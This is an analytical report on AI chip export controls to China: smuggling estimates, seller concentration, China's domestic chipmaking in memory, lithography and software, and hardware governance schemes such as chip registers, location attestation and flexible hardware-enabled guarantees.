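Nanos and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Measuring chips by the power they draw allows different models to be added together, but the number of chips then depends on the mix. An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply nearly 1.2 million of them. Nvidia's plans for its newer Rubin chips allow 2.5 kilowatts per chip, counting the whole site, so the same power would supply 600,000.

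If the chips were all H100s, they would provide about 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026, assuming that the total has kept growing at its recent rate. Though a small share of the total, this would be about four times the computing power of one of the largest data centres of late 2025. The chips could therefore matter a great deal to a few Chinese developers if those developers could bring enough of them together.

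SemiAnalysis believes that so many chips are missing mainly because its analysts, who track the AI chip supply chain, have consistently counted many more GPUs leaving factories than data centres outside China report installing. Much of this evidence is private, and the firm sells it to subscribers. Errors in either count would also affect the gap. Chips that a data centre has not yet reported, or that are in stored servers waiting for electricity, would look the same as smuggled chips in this comparison.

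The other argument uses public trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If Taiwan ships one server directly to China and another 74 arrive through Malaysia, Taiwan will record one export to China and China will record 75 imports from Taiwan. The ratio therefore shows that most of the trade is indirect, but not that it is illegal. The statistics also include ordinary servers, which exporters can sell to China freely.

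The prices are stronger evidence. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which rose steeply in 2026 and passed the figure for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that one Nvidia B300 chip costs $43,000, so the eight chips in a typical AI server would cost $344,000. If ordinary servers cost $20,000 and AI servers $400,000, an average of $350,000 would mean that about 87% of the machines were AI servers. High memory prices have made ordinary servers more expensive, but hardly enough to explain these averages.

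Some of these AI servers could have been exported legally. American officials have considered licences for H200 sales since January 2026, and customs records do not show which chip a server contains or whether its exporter had a licence. Still, a licensed exporter would have little reason to send so many machines through Indonesia and Malaysia.

The public data support less than SemiAnalysis's total of 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, much of it imported directly into China. At $400,000 for each eight-chip server, that would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. These would draw about 0.3 gigawatts at the H100's power level and 0.55 gigawatts at Rubin's, or between a fifth and just over a third of the total. The rest could have arrived in earlier years or by routes that the trade data do not capture, but the evidence for it is private.

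Large-scale diversion therefore looks very likely, and Huang's testimony leaves no doubt that some diversion occurs. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is much less certain. It also excludes chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries. These rentals were legal for most of this period and gave the companies computing power without moving any hardware to China.

### One seller or several

A buyer who wants to divert chips needs only one seller to approve the sale. Suppose such a buyer has a 10% chance of passing any one company's checks. With n companies that check independently, the chance of passing at least one is:

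1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

If each seller independently has a 10% chance of letting a prohibited sale through, the chance that at least one does so is 41% with five sellers, compared with 10% with one. A seller with few customers may also check buyers less carefully to win business from its competitors. On this reasoning, a market with several large sellers is much harder to police.

The result changes if the sellers share information. If one company's refusal led the other four to refuse, the buyer would have little more chance than with a single seller. Governments could require this, much as the United States and Japan once coordinated their supercomputer sales. The companies would have to tell each other or a regulator about their customers, which they dislike doing, and competition law would restrict what they could share directly.

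The calculation also assumes that the single seller screens buyers as well as each of the five would. A dominant company that carelessly approves half of all suspicious buyers would stop fewer of them than five independent companies that each approve 10%. Officials may not notice the problem, since they have no similar company's records for comparison. With several sellers, a sudden rise in one company's sales to Malaysia would stand out if the others' sales stayed level. Competitors would also have a reason to report a rival that was winning customers through lax checks.

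The US government can more easily threaten to punish a chip seller when there are several. The $8.5 million fine over IBM's computers at a Russian nuclear laboratory was the maximum, but tiny for a company of IBM's size. Suspending a company's right to export would hurt it far more. If the government suspended one of five equal sellers, foreign customers could turn to the other four, at least once those had enough chips. Suspending Nvidia would deprive allied countries of most of the AI chips they buy and might set off a stock-market crash, as both the government and Nvidia's executives know.

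In the 1990s, both IBM and Sun computers reached buyers whom the supercomputer controls were meant to exclude, so having several sellers does not guarantee good enforcement. But dealers, resale and upgrades caused most of the difficulty, and a single seller would have faced those problems too. Nvidia faces the same problems with dealers and resale today.

One cooperative seller is probably best for cutting buyers off quickly. A regulator who needs controls to last for many years has more reason to prefer three or four large sellers under the same rules, with a shared list of refused buyers and an independent record of how many chips each has shipped. TSMC could supply much of that record because it makes processors for nearly all of them. Without those arrangements, extra sellers would mostly give determined buyers more places to try.

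Regulators may soon have to set up such arrangements. Google and Amazon used to keep nearly all their chips in their own data centres but have begun selling them to other companies. Nvidia's tracking requirement does not apply to those chips, and the November rule applies only if someone exports them or moves them abroad.

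## How countries denied chips build their own

A country that cannot buy foreign chips can smuggle them, rent them abroad or make its own. Making them takes longest, but a foreign government cannot take away the resulting industry by tightening its rules. India and China built their own supercomputers after the United States blocked sales to them, and the Soviet Union tried to do the same for decades. China is now trying to make its own AI chips.

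### What denial sets off

Buyers usually stockpile first. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before American controls took effect. It assumes most went to Huawei, whose Ascend processors lead China's AI chip industry. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Such stocks can sustain production for a year or two while local suppliers prepare.

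Export controls also give local chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. According to figures cited by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from a claimed 95% before the controls to 55% in 2025. Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million chips that year. These sales help fund new designs, and customers who have no alternative find faults in the existing chips.

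Governments then add money and direction. China's main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. According to the journal American Affairs, a vice premier oversees a policy of preserving Huawei's leading role in the industry. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has come under pressure to push its foreign equipment to the limit to make Huawei's most advanced designs.

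The first local product is nearly always worse. Whether it catches up depends on how fast each side improves:

gap after t years = gap today × (foreign growth ÷ local growth)ᵗ

Suppose the foreign chip is eight times as fast as the local one and doubles in speed every two years. If the local chip doubles in speed every year, it will catch up in six years. If it also doubles every two years, it will keep improving but remain one-eighth as fast.

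### India's PARAM

The US government restricted use of the Cray at India's weather bureau. It also refused to let the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore buy a more powerful one, fearing that it could help India develop nuclear weapons and missiles. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune and gave it three years to build a machine that could do a billion floating-point operations per second.

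C-DAC introduced the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It used transputers, processors with built-in communication links from the English company INMOS. In a joint American and Russian paper, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) explained why governments could hardly prevent the use of transputers in supercomputers. A program written for one transputer could run unchanged on hundreds, and the circuit boards needed no advanced manufacturing. Stopping buyers from combining the chips would have meant disabling the links, which was impractical.

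Each transputer could do about 4 million operations per second, so the largest PARAM 8000, with 256 of them, reached the target of a billion. That roughly equalled the peak speed of a four-processor Cray X-MP. On real programs, the PARAM ran at perhaps 100 to 200 million operations per second.

India had built its own supercomputer but still relied on foreign chips. Later PARAM models used processors from Intel, Sun and IBM, and PARAM Siddhi-AI, installed in 2020, uses Nvidia's A100. C-DAC succeeded because the American refusal covered only finished supercomputers, and the parts remained on sale. Under today's AI chip controls, it would have had to start much earlier in the supply chain.

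### China's Sunway TaihuLight

Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou built with Intel processors, became the world's fastest in 2013. Its operators planned to roughly double its speed with newer Intel chips. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to the university that had designed it and to three Chinese supercomputing centres, citing work on nuclear explosives. The restrictions prevented Intel from supplying the upgrade.

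Sixteen months later China presented Sunway TaihuLight, a machine in Wuxi that used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. It led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, for two years.

| | Tianhe-2 (2013) | Sunway TaihuLight (2016) | Tianhe-2A (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of computing power | Intel accelerators and processors | Chinese SW26010 processors | Chinese Matrix-2000 accelerators |
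| Peak speed (petaflops) | 54.9 | 125.4 | 100.7 |
| Speed on the ranking's test (petaflops) | 33.9 | 93.0 | 61.4 |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second.

TaihuLight was almost certainly well advanced when Washington acted, so the dates don't support the common claim that it proves the refusal backfired. Designing a processor and producing 40,000 of them normally takes much longer than sixteen months, and the Sunway programme had already built a smaller supercomputer from its own chips in 2011.

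After it was refused Intel's accelerators, the university designed its own for Tianhe-2A, and the upgraded machine reached the planned speed about three years late. The refusal delayed the computer, but it also led China to build an accelerator it might not otherwise have built.

TaihuLight's weakness was memory. On a test that depends heavily on moving data, it first scored 0.37 petaflops, below the older Tianhe-2's 0.58. But the Sunway line kept improving, and in 2021 Chinese researchers reported a simulation on TaihuLight's successor that ran at 1.2 million trillion operations per second, though at lower precision.

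### Soviet and Russian computing

The Soviet Union had to replace far more than India did. CoCom, the Western export-control committee, restricted sales of computers, components and chipmaking equipment. Soviet policy also barred designers from using Western parts, according to Goodman, Levin and colleagues. From the late 1960s, Soviet industry copied IBM's System/360 computers, which gave it access to a large body of existing software but kept its computers years behind the originals.

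By the early 1990s, Russian factories still could not reliably mass-produce chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns, which limited each chip to about 30,000 transistors. Intel's 386 processor of 1985 had 275,000. Soviet engineers tried to compensate by linking many slow processors and writing better algorithms, but shortages of good storage devices also held them back.

The paper's Russian co-authors considered these efforts very successful for high-priority work. One of them headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the nuclear laboratory that later obtained IBM machines despite American refusals. The laboratory would have had less reason to obtain them if its Russian computers had been adequate.

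China's AI chip industry depends on imported equipment, which Soviet industry could not rely on, but it also has a huge commercial market and many competing designers. Its progress varies greatly between production steps.

### Chip designs

CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) ranks Huawei first among Chinese AI chip designers, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market.

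Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100 of 2022. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend. An assessment in Tom's Hardware places one version of the 950 between the H100 and the H200, but that ranking seems to rely on 4-bit performance, and those older Nvidia chips do not support 4-bit arithmetic directly.

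Huawei plans to upgrade its chips every year. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that Huawei had brought its next chip forward by nine months, to early 2027. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Huawei compensates by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips with fast links, compared with 72 in Nvidia's usual rack, and Huawei planned to ship a version with 8,192 by the end of 2026. Distant chips in the larger system must share connections, so its actual speed will depend on how well software keeps related work on nearby chips.

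### Manufacturing

SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC was using N+3 successfully for a Huawei phone processor but predicted low yields for large AI chips. Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, it falls exponentially with the area of the chip:

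yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, 18% for one of 665 and 12% for one of 800. The lower yield of larger dies probably explains why Huawei reduced the size of each processor die from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the 950.

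Even a 35% yield would not limit output much. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of that size, so about 50 would work. Making 1.5 million two-die Ascend chips a year would take 60,000 wafers, or 5,000 a month. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, though they also have to supply phone makers and other AI chip designers.

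### Memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The last column below converts its estimates into H100 equivalents.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower conventional memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
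| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so HBM limits China's total. Huawei designed the 950PR to process the user's input, the part of a model's work that depends least on memory bandwidth, and saves its scarce HBM for chips that generate the answer.

The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its HBM supplier. The estimates of smuggled HBM are even less certain, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual revenue at two distributors.

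SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory company, to increase the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CEIAS puts CXMT's technology three to four years behind the leaders. The stockpile of foreign-made HBM should run out in 2026. In September CNews, a Russian technology news site, reported that Chinese makers had raised AI chip prices by up to 50% in two months as memory costs rose.

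### Lithography and software

SMIC relies mainly on imported immersion DUV machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. They can make 7-nanometre chips by printing each layer in several passes, but every extra pass takes time and adds errors. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

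*China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, July 2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna had delivered the first five Chinese immersion machines, which chipmakers were testing on a 28-nanometre process. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), output should reach about 20 machines in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. At 20 a year, replacing the 180 imported machines would take nine years. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) reports that the Chinese machines rely on Japanese parts, so Japan could still slow production.

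ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the new machines as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, which had predicted a month earlier that commercial-scale Chinese production would come in the mid-2030s. Five machines under test don't refute that forecast, but 20 working machines in 2027 would make it look too cautious.

Chinese EUV is further away. A prototype in Shenzhen, finished in early 2025, produces EUV light but has made no working chips. Sources cited by Asia Times said the government wanted chips from it by 2028 but that 2030 was more realistic.

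Poor software limits what China can do with the chips it already has. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. Epoch AI reports that the developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. The software gap may be the easiest to close, because every developer forced onto Ascend chips helps Huawei find faults. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, claims that T-Head's chips can train very large models, but Alibaba makes those chips, so he has an interest in promoting them.

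### Total output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei makes just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. By Epoch's estimate, that figure could be as high as 6%.

Other Chinese designers add to Huawei's total. If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, the national total is about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's. But Huawei supplied only about half of the Chinese AI chips delivered in 2025. If the other designers' chips were as fast as Huawei's, the national total would be nearly 1.8 million, or 8% of Nvidia's.

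China would produce less AI computing power without foreign memory. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. That projection leaves out Huawei's 950PR chip, which uses conventional memory that may also be Chinese. Including the 950PR raises Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's.

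More HBM alone will not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia in computing power. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes a gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11-fold and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9-fold. The total gap would still be about 100-fold, and Huawei's weaker chips would contribute almost as much to it as its shortage of memory.

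Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Huawei is relying on stacking two layers of processor circuits to get around SMIC's limited transistor density in the years after 2030. It has begun with phone chips and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Chinese packaging firms are experienced, and American controls exclude much of the equipment used to bond the layers. But Nvidia expects to stack denser layers two years earlier than Huawei.

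### The shortage of November 2026

Chinese companies had been making up part of this shortfall by renting chips abroad. Overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of their AI computing power when the American rule of 19 November restricted such rentals, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). An American think tank had expected these rentals to grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The lost growth of about 1.8 million is alone twice Huawei's 2026 output.

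The effects differed between running models and training them. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reported that Tencent expected no effect on its cloud business, because it mainly ran models and needed a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips to do so. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its own model would take longer to train, adding, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's revenue from AI and cloud together grew 53% in the latest quarter, but Wu warned that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45%.

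Smaller developers had less to fall back on. Z.AI was already late with its next main model, and Moonshot AI said the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that Tencent might move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, nearly a fifth of the $12 billion that Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026.

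The suppliers could not deliver that much more. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of over a year for the latest chips. TSMC had also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the new rules, and that will send more orders to SMIC. HBM was the scarcest component for Huawei in 2026, but foundry capacity could become nearly as scarce in 2027.

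### Whether controls speed up the rival industry

Lau believes the controls will "speed up" China's chip industry because every Chinese company will have to rely on it. Nvidia has long made a similar argument. The market figures partly support this argument, since Chinese AI chips existed before 2022 but few buyers chose them over Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations defends the controls by arguing that Chinese production is too small to replace the chips they block. It expects Huawei's output to equal 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, down from 5% in 2025. Supporters of the controls can also point out that China was already building its own chip industry. Its state chip fund dates from 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the broad AI chip controls.

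Controls can make Chinese production grow faster and still leave China with less computing power for years than it would otherwise have. Before the controls, China accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100 equivalents, two and a half to four times what Chinese designers are making.

Much therefore depends on how long the denial lasts and what other countries do with the time. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis recommends as a middle course that Washington approve stronger chips for China only once Chinese companies can make something comparable. Chinese designers would then face competition just as their products became good enough to sell, but Chinese developers would also get better chips.

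### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A useful test would compare products under US export controls with similar uncontrolled ones. If controls drive substitution, Chinese production of the controlled products should grow faster after each rule.

The available comparisons suggest that much of the growth would have happened without export controls. China's share of the world memory chip market rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years, according to MERICS, a German research institute. CXMT achieved most of this with older types of memory that Chinese buyers could still import freely. The Chinese equipment maker Naura introduced its own machine for bonding stacked chips in March 2026, although China could still buy foreign ones. But Naura may have been preparing for future controls, so products that China can still import are an imperfect comparison.

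CXMT's HBM expansion suggests the opposite, since its planned sixfold increase in 2026 followed the controls of December 2024. But HBM makers everywhere were expanding to meet demand for AI, so a proper study would have to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of that demand.

Econometric research has so far produced more evidence about the sellers than about their Chinese competitors. Crosignani, Han and colleagues, in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), compared American firms that supplied Chinese companies placed under export controls with similar unaffected suppliers. The affected firms lost about $130 billion in market value and did not find enough new customers elsewhere. The study measures part of the cost of controls, but not how much faster Chinese competitors grew.

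*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) studies Napoleon's blockade of British trade, which kept out British cotton yarn more effectively in northern France than in the south. Mechanised spinning grew faster in the better-protected regions, and their advantage lasted after trade resumed. Temporary denial can therefore create a lasting industry. But French firms could build the spinning machines themselves, whereas China cannot yet build an EUV machine that makes chips.

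Chinese buyers did not go back to Nvidia when Washington began to license the H200 in 2026, which suggests that lack of choice was not their only reason for turning to local chips. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China despite having some licences, and that the Chinese government withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Those chips would have provided as much computing power as two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

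The refusal shows that Beijing would now give up a great deal of computing power to protect its chipmakers. Chinese companies still seek out Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so the refusal doesn't show that they prefer local ones. It also doesn't show what Beijing would have done if the United States had never imposed controls. Years of denial may have persuaded Chinese officials that foreign supply is too risky, in which case lifting the controls would not undo their effect.

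## Chip tracking, on-chip checks and compute treaties as hardware turns over

Export controls will affect China less as it makes more of its own chips. Chip tracking, on-chip checks and compute treaties are meant to show where chips are and what their owners do with them, so they could cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's if China took part. Each measure has to keep working for as long as the chips do, and some chips will still be in use after the companies that designed them have closed.

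| Plan | What it needs from chip makers | For how long | If a maker disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Serial numbers, production counts, sales records | As long as any chip works, though a copy of the records will do | Registered chips stay on the register, but unrecorded sales and unsold stock may vanish |
| On-chip checks | Built-in keys, signed firmware, certificates, often online servers | As long as the chip has to pass checks | Checks fail, and either owners lose their chips or someone turns the checks off |
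| Treaty with inspectors | Past sales records, access to factories | Mostly until the chip reaches a monitored data centre | Inspectors can still count and watch the chips |

### New chips and chips already sold

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. New chips come from few factories, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Chips already sold are spread among many owners. Smugglers leave no formal records, some chips are in military data centres that states would rather not open to inspectors, and a government that expects a treaty may stockpile chips before it takes effect.

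Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. The table shows the ratings most relevant to hardware.

| Development | Reversibility |
|---|---|
| Governments cannot track existing chips | Difficult |
| Governments cannot track new production | Difficult |
| Owners defeat the monitoring of known chips | Reversible |
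| Developers can train across many small clusters | Difficult |
| Training becomes more efficient, or new kinds of AI need less compute | Almost impossible |
| States refuse international inspection | Reversible |

These are the judgements of one researcher, Barnett. His text is more pessimistic than his table in one place, where he writes that a wide spread of AI chips might be "effectively irreversible". He gives existing and new chips the same rating for different reasons. New production is fairly easy to track while few factories exist, but once another country has built its own, no rule can remove its knowledge of how to do so. Barnett also points out that untracked chips become more dangerous as training methods improve, because each one can do more.

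A chip register can survive the failure of a chip designer if someone else holds a copy. Without a copy, even an orderly sale of the company can leave gaps. After Groq's deal with Nvidia, for example, it was unclear who owned any unsold chips. Commodity hardware is harder to track because shops sell gaming cards to millions of people. A register of every card would take far more work than one of data-centre chips and would help find few dangerous projects.

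### How long a rule for new chips takes to work

Suppose a register covers every chip made after a certain date and none made before it. Its coverage grows as new chips arrive and owners retire old ones. If total computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, and owners retire a fraction *r* of the old computing power each year, then:

share outside the register after t years = ((1 − r) ÷ g)ᵗ

Nobody has measured the retirement rate well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Barnett and two co-authors, says AI chips typically last only a few years, which would suggest a rate of about 25%. But Amazon has reportedly never retired an A100 server, which suggests a much lower rate. The table therefore includes results for different assumed retirement rates.

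| Annual growth factor | Old chips retired each year | Years to cover 50% | Years to cover 90% | Years to cover 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (Epoch AI's estimate since 2022) | 10% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.4 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 1 (no growth) | 25% | 2.4 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 1 (no growth) | 10% | 6.6 | 22 | 44 |

At recent growth rates, a register of only new chips would cover 90% of the world's AI computing power in under two years, almost regardless of how quickly old chips were retired. If growth stopped, it would take eight to 22 years. A collapse in AI spending could slow growth sharply, and so could a treaty. The draft treaty would let its governing council cap chip production at little more than the number needed to replace old chips, which would slow the register's coverage when it was needed most.

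Even a small unregistered share can be a large amount of computing power. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing at its recent rate, it reached about 52 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. Suppose a register of new chips starts then, growth continues at the same rate, and 10% of old chips are retired each year. After two years, only 7% of computing power would be unregistered, but that would be about 42 million H100 equivalents, nearly three times the world's total AI computing power in late 2025.

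Scher and his co-authors argue against plans that cover only new chips, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, whatever their share of the total. Under the limits they propose, a small number could be enough. They would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Assuming, as they do, 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak rate, 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in about 12 days.

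Finding most of the old chips may still be manageable, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that share has held, other owners, including buyers of smuggled chips, have about 15 million H100 equivalents. The treaty's drafters think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100 equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

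### How a chip can prove where it is

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location measures the delay in a message:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret stored inside it, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature with the matching public key and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster. If a server messages a chip and gets a reply within 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Such a reply to a server in Singapore could rule out the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies but cannot make it seem closer.

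In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect measurements from several servers to place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A location check fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because a computer beside the server could then respond in place of a chip in another country. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this the main security problem with location checks.

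### How a chip can prove what it is running

A chip can also provide evidence of the software it runs, and Nvidia's H100 already has the main features this requires. Nvidia fuses keys into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) carries a valid signature. It then produces a signed report on its state, which a separate processor can verify. Nvidia designed these features for customers who share cloud machines, and they do not protect the chip against physical attacks.

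Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would go much further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the case would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data and sign statements about the AI chip's work. Processors in different cases could combine their statements, letting a developer prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything about the model.

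If someone opened the case, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Owners could use the guarantee processor only to prove claims about their own work, or a group of governments could set rules for it to enforce.

No one has built a complete flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them "conceptual hardware modules" and recommends developing simpler licensing schemes in parallel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, including these:

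| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Needs engineering | Chip registers, location checks by software, attestation built on existing commercial features |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, flexHEGs, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties have signed |

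Location checks have since moved forward, because Nvidia began requiring some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool in November 2026.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The formula above gives about four years for 90% coverage if computing power grows by 60% and owners retire 10% of old chips each year. At the recent growth rate, reaching that coverage would take about half as long.

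Adding devices to existing chips could save time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers such retrofits, along with firmware-only changes. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But technicians can retrofit only the chips they can find, so retrofitting depends on tracking.

### Keys, firmware and servers after a maker fails

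A designer could sell 100,000 chips with built-in checks and go bankrupt three years later, when the chips may still have years of use left. This is plausible, since Peddie expected most AI processor companies to disappear by 2030. Someone else would then have to take over three jobs.

Someone must hold the signing keys, because without them nobody can approve new firmware or renew the chips' licences. If a liquidator carelessly sells the keys along with other assets, the buyer can sign firmware that lets a chip report whatever its owner wants.

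The chips would also need a new firmware supplier, because people keep finding security flaws. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its AI chip unless the owner installs updates regularly, for example every three months. On that schedule, all 100,000 chips would stop working within three months of the last update, even if their owners had obeyed every rule.

The third job is to run the servers that measure location, publish certificates or issue licences. This job is the easiest to hand over, as long as the new operator also gets the keys.

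Some designs make a handover harder. In one proposal for off-switches, each chip contains thousands of small circuits that need a signed licence to keep working. An H100 could hold 10,000 of them in less than 1% of its area. Each circuit has the public key permanently wired in, so neither a thief nor a lawful successor can replace it. If the matching private key is lost, the chip can never receive another licence.

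A different scheme would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. The bankrupt company's 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000.

A regulator can instead let chips keep running normally after their licences expire. That protects lawful owners, but it gives dishonest ones a reason to cut their chips off from the licence server. Neither option is good, and the regulator has to choose between them before the chips leave the factory.

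Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, so that engineers outside the original company can inspect and repair it. The update interval would be adjustable, and the owner, a regulator or a quorum of states could control the rules. The proposal would reduce dependence on one company's engineers, but a signing key would still be needed, because the chip will reject any repair without a valid signature.

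Changes in chip design cause less trouble for flexHEGs than for checks built deep into one processor, since a standard guarantee processor could sit beside many kinds of chip. Cryptography is a bigger concern, because if the cryptographic method wired into a chip becomes unsafe, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

### Intel's retirement of an attestation service

Intel has already shut down an attestation service that customers' machines relied on. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of many Intel processors, creates an area of memory that the machine's other software cannot read. Older processors used a method called EPID to show a remote party that a program was running in this area. The remote party sent the chip's signed statement to an Intel server, which confirmed whether it was genuine.

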